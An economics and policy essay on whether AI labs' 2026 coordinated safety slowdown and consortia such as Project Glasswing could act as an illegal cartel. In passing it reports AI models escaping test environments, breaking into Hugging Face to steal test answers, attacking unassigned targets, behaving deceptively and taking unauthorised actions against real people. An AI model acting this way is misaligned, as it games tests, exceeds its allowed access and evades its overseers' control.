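Each lab in such a pact would be tempted to break it. Economists use a repeated game, in which the same firms choose again and again whether to cooperate, to explain what might stop them. Firms can also cooperate without an explicit agreement, through tacit collusion, in which each holds back expecting its competitors to do the same. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that this works only if the others would retaliate against a firm that cheats, and if its future loss would outweigh the immediate gain from cheating.

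Suppose a lab earns C per period while all the labs cooperate, D in a period when it alone cheats, and N per period when they all compete normally. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

A lab that always cooperates earns C in every period, which is worth C ÷ (1 − δ) today. A lab that cheats earns D once, after which the pact collapses and it earns N in every later period. That is worth D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

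δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

Suppose two labs each earn 10 a year if both hold back and 4 if both race. A lab that races while the other holds back earns 18, because it wins many of the other's customers. The threshold for the discount factor δ is then (18 − 10) ÷ (18 − 4), or about 0.57. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cheat earns 18 in both years, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 8 ÷ 14 and the threshold rises to about 0.76.

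A discount factor of 0.7 lies between the two thresholds. A lab might have one that low if it could borrow at 10 percent a year and saw a 23 percent chance each year that an outsider's breakthrough would wipe out the market. For this lab, cooperating is worth 33.3 today. Cheating is worth 27.3 if the other lab notices after one year, so the pact holds, but 37.1 if the other lab takes two years to notice, so the pact fails.

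Anthropic made verification a condition of its offer to slow down, because otherwise a cautious lab might slow down while a careless one overtakes it. But under the formula, inspections that reveal a secret training run within one year instead of two would also lower the threshold for a profitable cartel from 0.76 to 0.57, whatever the labs' reasons for slowing down.

In the 1920s the world's leading light-bulb makers formed a cartel, known as Phoebus, and agreed on a life of about 1,000 hours for ordinary household bulbs, less than many bulbs then lasted. To verify compliance, factories sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland, and companies whose bulbs lasted too long paid fines. The makers had a technical reason for the limit, since a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity, and a British official inquiry accepted in 1951 that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise.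 But the technical reason doesn't explain why the makers needed fines to stop one another from selling longer-lasting bulbs to customers who preferred them.

### Practices that make collusion easier

Safety proposals include several possible facilitating practices, which make collusion easier to reach or sustain. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's plan for coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes, combines most of them. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a lab whose model fails pauses work on it. The other labs then receive notice, pause work on similar models and stop publishing related research. Work resumes once the developer has made the model safe enough.

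Common capability thresholds set the point where every lab should stop. Without such a limit, colluding firms have trouble agreeing on what counts as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether not upsetting a competitor means only not cutting prices, or also not improving quality. A shared threshold settles that question, much as the agreed AdBlue tank sizes did for the German carmakers. The effect on competition depends heavily on what the threshold measures. A limit on how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon leaves labs free to compete on nearly everything customers pay for, while a limit on general ability or training compute restricts the product itself.

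Advance notice of a release gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare for what the model can do. If competitors also receive the notice, they can prepare their own releases or price cuts. A lab that breaks a joint limit may then earn little by doing so, because the others can retaliate almost as soon as its model goes on sale. Labs could avoid most of this problem by notifying only the government and the organizations that need to prepare.

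Labs can also learn about a competitor's plans from shared evaluation results. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times evaluated each other's models before release. An outside team may find dangers that the developer missed, but it also learns how good the next product is. Vipra and Korinek warn that labs evaluating one another might also agree to be lenient. Abbott recommends aggregating and anonymising shared information, and Ivaldi and colleagues agree that combined figures make a cheat harder to identify. With so few labs, though, aggregating them may hide very little. If two labs publish an average score of 60, the one that scored 50 knows that the other scored 70.

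Labs can coordinate without meeting by saying publicly that they will slow down if others do, because this tells competitors how they would respond. Altman said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Four customers have since sued, alleging an illegal agreement, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026).

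Such statements also have a legitimate audience, because people who want a law have to tell legislators and voters what they would accept. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Competitors learn much less about what a lab will do next month from a request for tools than from a promise to delay a particular model.

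A common evaluator reveals less commercial information to rival labs than mutual testing does, but it may enforce a cartel better. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between labs. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, and the auditor could easily catch a lab that cheated.

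### Research on agreements not to innovate

Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research "very unlikely". Firms cannot easily see what is happening in a competitor's laboratory, nobody knows which projects will succeed, and results take years. A competitor that falls behind may be keeping its promise or may just have had bad luck. The German emissions cartel shows that firms can sometimes overcome these problems, at least when they can agree on something measurable, such as the size of a tank. AI developers may find this easier than firms in most industries, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The verification that safety advocates want would make collusion easier still.

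Slower innovation could also make it easier for labs to collude on price. Ivaldi and colleagues modelled two equal firms with identical products. In each period, with probability ρ, one firm makes a breakthrough that drives the other out. A firm that may not survive has less reason to protect future profits, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)). If ρ is 30 percent, the threshold is 0.71. If a pacing agreement cut ρ to 10 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.56, even if the labs never discussed prices.

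Other research concerns firms that collude on price while competing to innovate or expand. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, call this "semicollusion" and examine whether competition over long-term investment undermines the agreement on price. Fershtman and Pakes (1999), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, found that price collusion can leave customers better off. In their model, the colluding industry offers more and better products, which more than makes up for the higher prices.

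Customers gain in Fershtman and Pakes's model because higher prices give the firms more reason to invest in better products. This result doesn't support a pacing agreement, because the agreement would restrict those improvements and customers would lose the benefit that offsets the higher prices. Any justification would have to come from the harm that slower progress prevents.

### Why an AI cartel might fail

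Collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain. In the simplest model in Ivaldi and colleagues' report, a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and a price war then eliminates everyone's profit. Collusion can last only if firms value a dollar of next period's profit at 50 cents or more today when there are two firms, 67 cents when there are three and 75 cents when there are four.

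Unequal labs would also disagree about terms. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when firms split the market equally, the one with the better product is more tempted to cheat, because it earns more from each customer it steals and has less to fear from a price war. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (Bos and Marini, 2018) assumes instead that each firm keeps the market share it had before the cartel. In that case, the firm that earned the smallest margin under competition is most tempted to cheat. Similarly, the leading AI lab would lose its lead if every lab had to stop at the same level of capability, while the other labs would stay behind if each stopped where it was.

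A single unwilling lab can be enough to prevent collusion. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that the labs could imitate the oil-exporting countries that jointly limit production, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part and fierce competition seems "hard-coded" into technology executives. The others could offer such a firm a larger share of the market to cooperate, but they can give up only so much of their own. In Ivaldi and colleagues' example of three firms, if two have a discount factor of 0.8, each needs at least 20 percent of the market to keep colluding. That leaves at most 60 percent for the third, which will still cheat if its discount factor is below 0.4.

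The executives' rivalry is weaker evidence against a cartel than Meta's refusal, because cartels need common interests more than friendship. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic get on so badly that they would not hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister, but Iran and Iraq both stayed in OPEC while they fought each other for most of the 1980s. Doctorow points out that the biggest technology companies once secretly agreed not to poach each other's engineers, even though they competed hard.

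Outsiders are a more serious threat to a cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two colluding firms that know an outsider may enter in any period and drive the price down to cost. If the chance of entry is 50 percent, the threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and at 90 percent it rises to 0.91. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. If the American labs stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, customers would have an equally good alternative for about nine months of that year. But Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn partly from the American models.

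Retaliation might also come too late. Ivaldi and colleagues note that when an investment is irreversible, a firm that breaks an agreement to limit capacity can present its competitors with a fait accompli. An AI lab that secretly trained a much better model would likewise keep it after the pact collapsed. Suppose the lab earned 18 in the year it cheated and then, thanks to its lead, 11 a year instead of 4. Both figures exceed the 10 a year it would earn by cooperating, so it would gain from cheating whatever its discount factor. A model that could design its own successors might give a lab such a lead.

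Market growth makes collusion easier to sustain because future profits are larger than today's. In the two-firm model, a market that grows by 50 percent each period needs a discount factor of only 0.33. But Ivaldi and colleagues warn that growing markets often attract new firms. Pressure from investors could make an agreement either harder or easier to keep. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown and note that Anthropic was preparing a potentially record-breaking share offering. A lab about to sell shares wants to report fast growth, which may tempt it to cheat on an agreement, but lower research spending would also please investors.

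Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Anyone who dismisses the danger of a cartel because the labs could never keep to an agreement has the same reason to doubt even a sincere pact to slow down for safety.

### Why a short delay might still pay

A cartel can be profitable even if it doesn't last. Suppose several labs agree to delay releases for three months, which raises each lab's profit by $500 million a month. Meanwhile, outsiders win customers who would have brought each lab $1 billion in profit. Each lab still comes out $500 million ahead, even if the pact collapses at the end of the three months.

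But a short pact cannot rely on the fear of retaliation. If everyone knows that it ends in March, no lab fears punishment for cheating in March. The labs then expect the pact to fail in March whatever they do, so they have no reason to comply in February either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Something else has to keep them from cheating, such as fines or the time it takes to build a model.

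A joint pause in training is easier to sustain than a joint pause in releases, because a lab that cheats has to wait longer to profit. If a model takes six months to train and test, a lab that secretly starts on the first day of a three-month pause has nothing to sell when the pause ends. It will be ahead later, but the other labs have time to find out and start their own runs. During a pause in releases, a lab with a finished model can break the agreement and start selling it any day.

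### When the gain is fewer accidents

A safety pact and a cartel solve the same collective-action problem, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs can be identical. In the two-lab example, each lab earns 10 when both hold back and 4 when both race, so racing costs each lab 6. In a cartel, that loss comes from cutting prices and spending more on training, while in a safety pact it might come from expected accidents and the lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws that would follow. If a lab that cheats still earns 18 after allowing for its own risk of accidents, the threshold is 0.57 in both cases.

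An outsider would also see the same behaviour under either pact. Each lab says it will hold back only if the others do, asks for inspections and gets angry when somebody cheats. A single pact can also be both kinds at once, with 3 of the 6 coming from lower spending and 3 from fewer accidents.

A safety pact and a cartel both make customers wait longer for better models, but only the safety pact protects people from accidents. Vipra and Korinek note that the lower output of a concentrated market might be beneficial if AI models harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The labs' profits reflect little of that harm unless somebody makes them pay for it, so what they earn from a pause may have little to do with how many lives it saves. To tell whether a pause protects people, an outsider needs evidence about what the delayed models could do and whether the extra time makes them less dangerous.

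## Was the September 2026 call to slow AI development the start of a cartel?

By December 2026, the labs' September call to slow down had not visibly turned into a cartel. No joint limit on training or releases had become public, and OpenAI had released a new model in November. But some of the labs had talked privately for weeks before the call, and outsiders do not know what they discussed.

### From a petition to a promise

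The call grew out of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition in which lab employees asked Washington to help develop tools for slowing AI down. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The AI Daily Brief points out that they signed as individuals, whereas companies had signed that month's letter on open weights. That distinction means little for a signer who runs the company, as Amodei does. Anthropic employed 533 of the first 1,134 signatories, and OpenAI employed 330.

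Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers. He told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is that in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

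He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from studying them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Outsiders could partly check this argument by seeing whether a lab that slows down puts more people and computing into safety research.

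Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the one that could restrain competition, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

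Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Hassabis also agreed publicly.

On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The quick replies of 12 September were therefore less spontaneous than they looked.

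### What the subscribers allege

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

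The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

They also use Amodei's request for a waiver against the labs, arguing that asking for one showed the companies knew the conduct was risky, and that going ahead without one showed intent. The first half of this argument would also count against an honest company, since we would expect a lab with nothing to hide to ask permission in public. If judges accepted it, labs would learn not to ask for waivers.

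The second half depends on what the labs went ahead with. Altman's full remark was that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant letting in evaluators and publishing test results, which OpenAI could do alone, or agreeing with competitors on how fast to improve models, which is what the plaintiffs object to.

The plaintiffs say that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. If it made a $20 subscription worth $2 less a month to each of 10 million people for a year, they would lose $240 million, which the law would triple to $720 million. To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show which models the labs would otherwise have released, and when. The private plaintiffs in the American smog litigation never reached that stage. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, when subscribers could hardly have lost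 much.

The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, according to the Associated Press, or to labs asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Stan adds that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

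The lawsuit is therefore a poor test of whether safety was a pretext. The plaintiffs could win even if Amodei believes everything in his essay, just as the engineers' society lost despite its concern about dangerous buildings. They could also lose against a company that used safety as a pretext but stopped short of making an agreement.

The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing, and no jury has heard the case. Early arguments in such cases are often about whether the plaintiffs have described an agreement at all. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. They quoted an executive who said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make money but would not be right. The Supreme Court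 held that this was not enough, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. The AI executives went further by publicly endorsing a competitor's proposal, but they could have done so without promising to act on it.

### Why officials were suspicious

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson reacted at a Georgetown University event on 15 September, saying that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

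The combination does deserve more suspicion than either request alone, because regulation that kept outsiders out would stop customers from escaping a joint slowdown.

The risk of a cartel depends on what the labs requested. Amodei asked for a waiver covering certain conversations. He also wanted governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, which would do little to keep out a start-up. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. If that is accurate, the companies sought much more than Amodei had publicly requested. Labs can compare test results under a narrow waiver, but they would need a broad one to agree on when to release their products.

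President Trump thought the labs' proposals would hurt the labs themselves. He called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Ferguson, whom Trump had made FTC chairman, thought the companies wanted regulation because it would protect them. A company can gain from regulation that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more, which answers Trump's question. But that doesn't make Ferguson right, because a strict limit on the most capable models would mainly restrict the companies that asked for it, and their rivals further back would gain.

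Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. But the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

Sacks advised going ahead without a new framework. If a lab can be as careful as it likes under existing law, it has to explain why it needs an exemption. The labs can point to their collective-action problem, but so could a company that only wanted to protect its profits. Informal encouragement from officials would also give the labs little protection in court. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

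### What did the labs agree to?

The clearest shared commitment was to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic promised this first, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same". Letting them in does not delay a product or raise its price, but their inspections could help police a cartel if the labs also agreed on a limit.

The replies were much vaguer about slowing down. Neither Altman's post nor Musk's three-word reply included a date, a level of capability or an amount of computing. The German carmakers and the light-bulb makers, by contrast, had agreed on exact figures. A lab that wanted to comply could not have worked out from the September replies which model to hold back or for how long.

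Public statements can be specific enough to start a cartel. In 2010 the FTC accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to collude, partly through a conference call with investors. U-Haul's chairman had said on the call that the company would keep its prices up for a while to see whether Budget followed, and that it could tolerate a price difference of 3 to 5 percent.

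The private talks could have supplied the missing details. Three competitors who meet for several weeks can agree on a timetable without publishing it, but they can also spend that time discussing how to stop agents from escaping a test environment. Minutes of the talks would be much better evidence than the public posts, and if the lawsuit proceeds, a judge could order the companies to hand over such records. According to Stan, Lehane's remarks concerned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the case that SpaceXAI joined an agreement looks weaker.

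Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that fits the cartel reading rather well. A month earlier, he said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hurt the frontier labs' business. The two statements are compatible if he meant in September that no frontier lab would lose ground to another. But customers lose the benefit of competition when no lab can gain ground on another, so the phrase could describe either a safety pact or a cartel.

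Anthropic had commercial reasons to like a slowdown. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. If every lab slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead and spend less on training. This explains Altman's support less well, since he would be agreeing to keep OpenAI behind. OpenAI might have welcomed the savings or been frightened by what its own agents had done at Hugging Face.

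### Did anything slow down?

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

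A joint promise to delay releases could also have produced the gap in October, but OpenAI gave a reason specific to one model and returned to the market within weeks. A cartel member would have had little reason to give up the benefit of waiting so soon, unless the others had agreed to such a short delay. OpenAI's explanation would be more credible if GPT-6.2 did better on the tests its predecessor failed, and less credible if OpenAI lowered the standard or if competitors postponed their own models for the same weeks without any failed tests.

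*Fortune* reported on 26 September that OpenAI was also pausing training, for the second time, and that its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The repeated escapes give OpenAI a good reason to pause regardless of what its competitors do, so the pause is weak evidence of an agreement with them.

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had also delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Customers may not feel such a delay for months, because a lab can keep releasing models it has already trained. If Anthropic held back while OpenAI was preparing a new release, it accepted a disadvantage that a cartel member would normally refuse. If it held back because OpenAI had promised to do the same, the delay would fit the plaintiffs' account. Training schedules, and any messages in which one lab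 told another its plans, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Anthropic could also have a commercial motive to delay without colluding, since spending less on training would improve its accounts before its share offering. The *Buist* plaintiffs would have no complaint about such a delay.

We can learn little from prices so far. The plaintiffs' theory does not depend on a price rise, since they complain of paying the same for a worse product. A break in the long fall in the price of AI of a given quality would be more useful evidence. R Street estimates that this price has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. If that fall took three years at a steady rate, the price would normally drop by about 12 percent in the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between one model and the next.

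### Who stayed out?

Meta did not join the call, although its chief scientist had signed the July petition. Because Zuckerberg refused, customers still had a rich competitor that had not promised to slow down.

Chinese developers also kept releasing models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. By Raschka's measure, it matched what the closed labs had first offered around 1 September. If the four American labs had frozen their public models on the day of Amodei's essay, a downloadable competitor would have come close to them in about eight weeks. A brief pause could be profitable in that time, but a lasting cartel would be hard to sustain.

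Meta did sign a voluntary accord on 29 September. Trump and Zuckerberg signed it at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to examine the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the promised measures limits how fast a company improves its models.

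The accord is weak evidence against the cartel reading. Companies that wanted official cover for a joint slowdown signed a document that did not provide it, but Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and the labs may have accepted the best terms available. Amodei said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Trump called the accord "morally" binding. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, objected that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Unlike the *Buist* plaintiffs, who feared that the companies had promised one another too much, she thought they had promised too little. The FTC also confirmed that week that it was investigating several AI companies. It said the investigation concerned deception and harm to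 consumers, so the investigation did not directly address Ferguson's suspicion about barriers to entry.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for laws to pace AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for this legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects this kind of request, and the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to it.

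Unlike a private pact, a legal speed limit would also bind Meta. That would make the slowdown more effective as a safety measure, and more profitable if the labs wanted a cartel. The limit's effect on competition, like that of a shared capability threshold, would depend on what it restricted. If Congress restricted only how far AI may design new AI without human control, labs could still compete by hiring better researchers, cutting prices and building better products.

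## Can safety consortia exclude smaller firms?

A safety consortium can put smaller firms at a disadvantage by giving its members something useful that outsiders cannot get, even if it doesn't ask for a law or slow anyone down. In AI, this worry applies to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the Frontier Model Forum, and a standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began planning in 2026.

### How outsiders can lose without a law

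Selective membership matters most when the members control something that competitors need. The Associated Press, a cooperative that gathers news for the newspapers that own it, used to make it hard for its members' competitors to join. In 1945 the Supreme Court found that this violated the Sherman Act. But in 1985 the Court declined to treat an office-supply cooperative's expulsion of a retailer without a hearing as automatically (per se) illegal. It reasoned that a retailer can usually compete without belonging to such a cooperative, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something essential.

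A consortium can also give its members a head start. If a dozen software companies get a model that finds security flaws, and their competitors get it six months later, the members can spend those months repairing their products. Attackers may then turn to the competitors' products, and customers may switch to the members' safer ones.

Companies that write a standard tend to describe what they already do. A standard might require, for example, that a developer be able to cut off any user within an hour. A closed lab can do that today, while an open-weight developer cannot, even if its model is harmless.

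Private standards are voluntary, but customers and insurers can make them hard to ignore, as they did with the electrical code that left out plastic conduit. Suppose a bank pays a certified lab $1 million a year, and a start-up offers an equally good model for $800,000. If the bank's insurer charges $300,000 more to cover an uncertified model, the bank will stay with the lab.

Smaller AI labs already worry that safety reviews could favour their larger competitors. In August 2026 the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets officials review a model for up to 30 days before its release. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. That spares their developers a delay, but it may also push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved".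 The government also has not published its list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models. These fears concern a government scheme rather than a consortium, and nobody has yet traced a lost sale to it. But they are a reason to doubt that an exemption from testing always helps the exempt firm.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, soon after the existence of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, leaked. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model.

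Partners could use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities. The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. But Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use, and pledged $4 million to open-source security groups. So the main obstacle for a small firm was getting Anthropic's approval, not paying for the model.

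On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In an essay for ProMarket, Madhavi Singh warns that the project could become a front for an illegal cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers joint refusals to deal, and Singh thinks this one could be illegal per se. Google can make its browser safer while companies with competing products have to wait, and CrowdStrike gets a model that smaller security firms cannot have. The partners also exchange sensitive information and best practices. Singh fears that this could align their market behaviour, or that the practices could become standards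 that keep newcomers out. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies run critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were missing.

A weak point in the legal argument is that Section 1 requires an agreement, and a company is normally free to decide alone who may buy its product. Anthropic presents the choice of partners as its own. The argument would be stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had a say in whether their competitors were admitted. Anthropic writes that the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with its existing partners, but does not say whether they commented on the candidates.

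There is a strong security reason for limiting access, because anyone who can use Mythos to find and repair flaws can also use it to break in. Anthropic wrote in June that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to prevent such misuse. Each additional organisation with access also makes theft or abuse of that access more likely. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of letting that happen in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5 percent with 50 organisations, 18 percent with 200 and more than 99 percent with 5,000.

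Singh points out that AI companies have raised false alarms before. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the harm it had warned of did not follow. Some critics saw the secrecy around Mythos as marketing too, though later evidence counts against that. Anthropic reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although this is the company's own figure. Nolan reports that Mythos 5, a later model, took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July during tests by the British institute AISI. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards.

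Mythos is dangerous enough to justify keeping the group small, but that doesn't determine which firms should be in it. Choosing organisations by how many people depend on their software is a sensible way to reduce harm, and it will nearly always favour large companies. The choice of security firms is harder to justify. A rule that partners may use Mythos only for defence restricts Apple and JPMorganChase, which sell phones and banking, much more than it restricts CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell defence. When the security firms check their own software for flaws, they protect everyone who runs it. But if they also used Mythos to check their customers' systems, they could offer a service that no excluded competitor could match. It is not obvious that a small security firm that met Anthropic's requirements would have been more likely to leak the model than a large one.

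Outsiders got some help. Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans code with its public models, and offered its search tools to trusted security teams that asked for them. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, every company that uses Linux benefits. But nobody with access to Mythos was checking the private code of small firms outside the project.

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 had Mythos, or at most one in a thousand of those expected to need such tools. Zhipu's newest open-weight model had reportedly caught up with Mythos by September, so the first partners had roughly five months before their competitors, and attackers, could download something comparable.

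Singh does not name any company that was harmed by lacking Mythos. Good evidence would be a company that attackers broke into during those months through a flaw Mythos would probably have found, or a security firm that lost a contract because a partner had Mythos and it did not. The essay appeared within weeks of the leak, too early for much harm to have become visible.

### The Frontier Model Forum

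The Frontier Model Forum chooses its members partly by what they build. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, they opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and will contribute to joint work. They also promised a public library of solutions in the announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

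The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. If that means the best models at the time of application, it rules out any developer a few months behind, including the developers of the strongest open-weight models. If it means the best models of July 2023, almost every serious developer now qualifies. Whoever judges applications has a lot of discretion, especially in deciding whether a competitor's commitment to safety is strong enough.

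A small lab doesn't have to join the Forum to use what it publishes, but members also receive private warnings. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would tell one another how malicious users get around safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease fears that antitrust law would limit such cooperation. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

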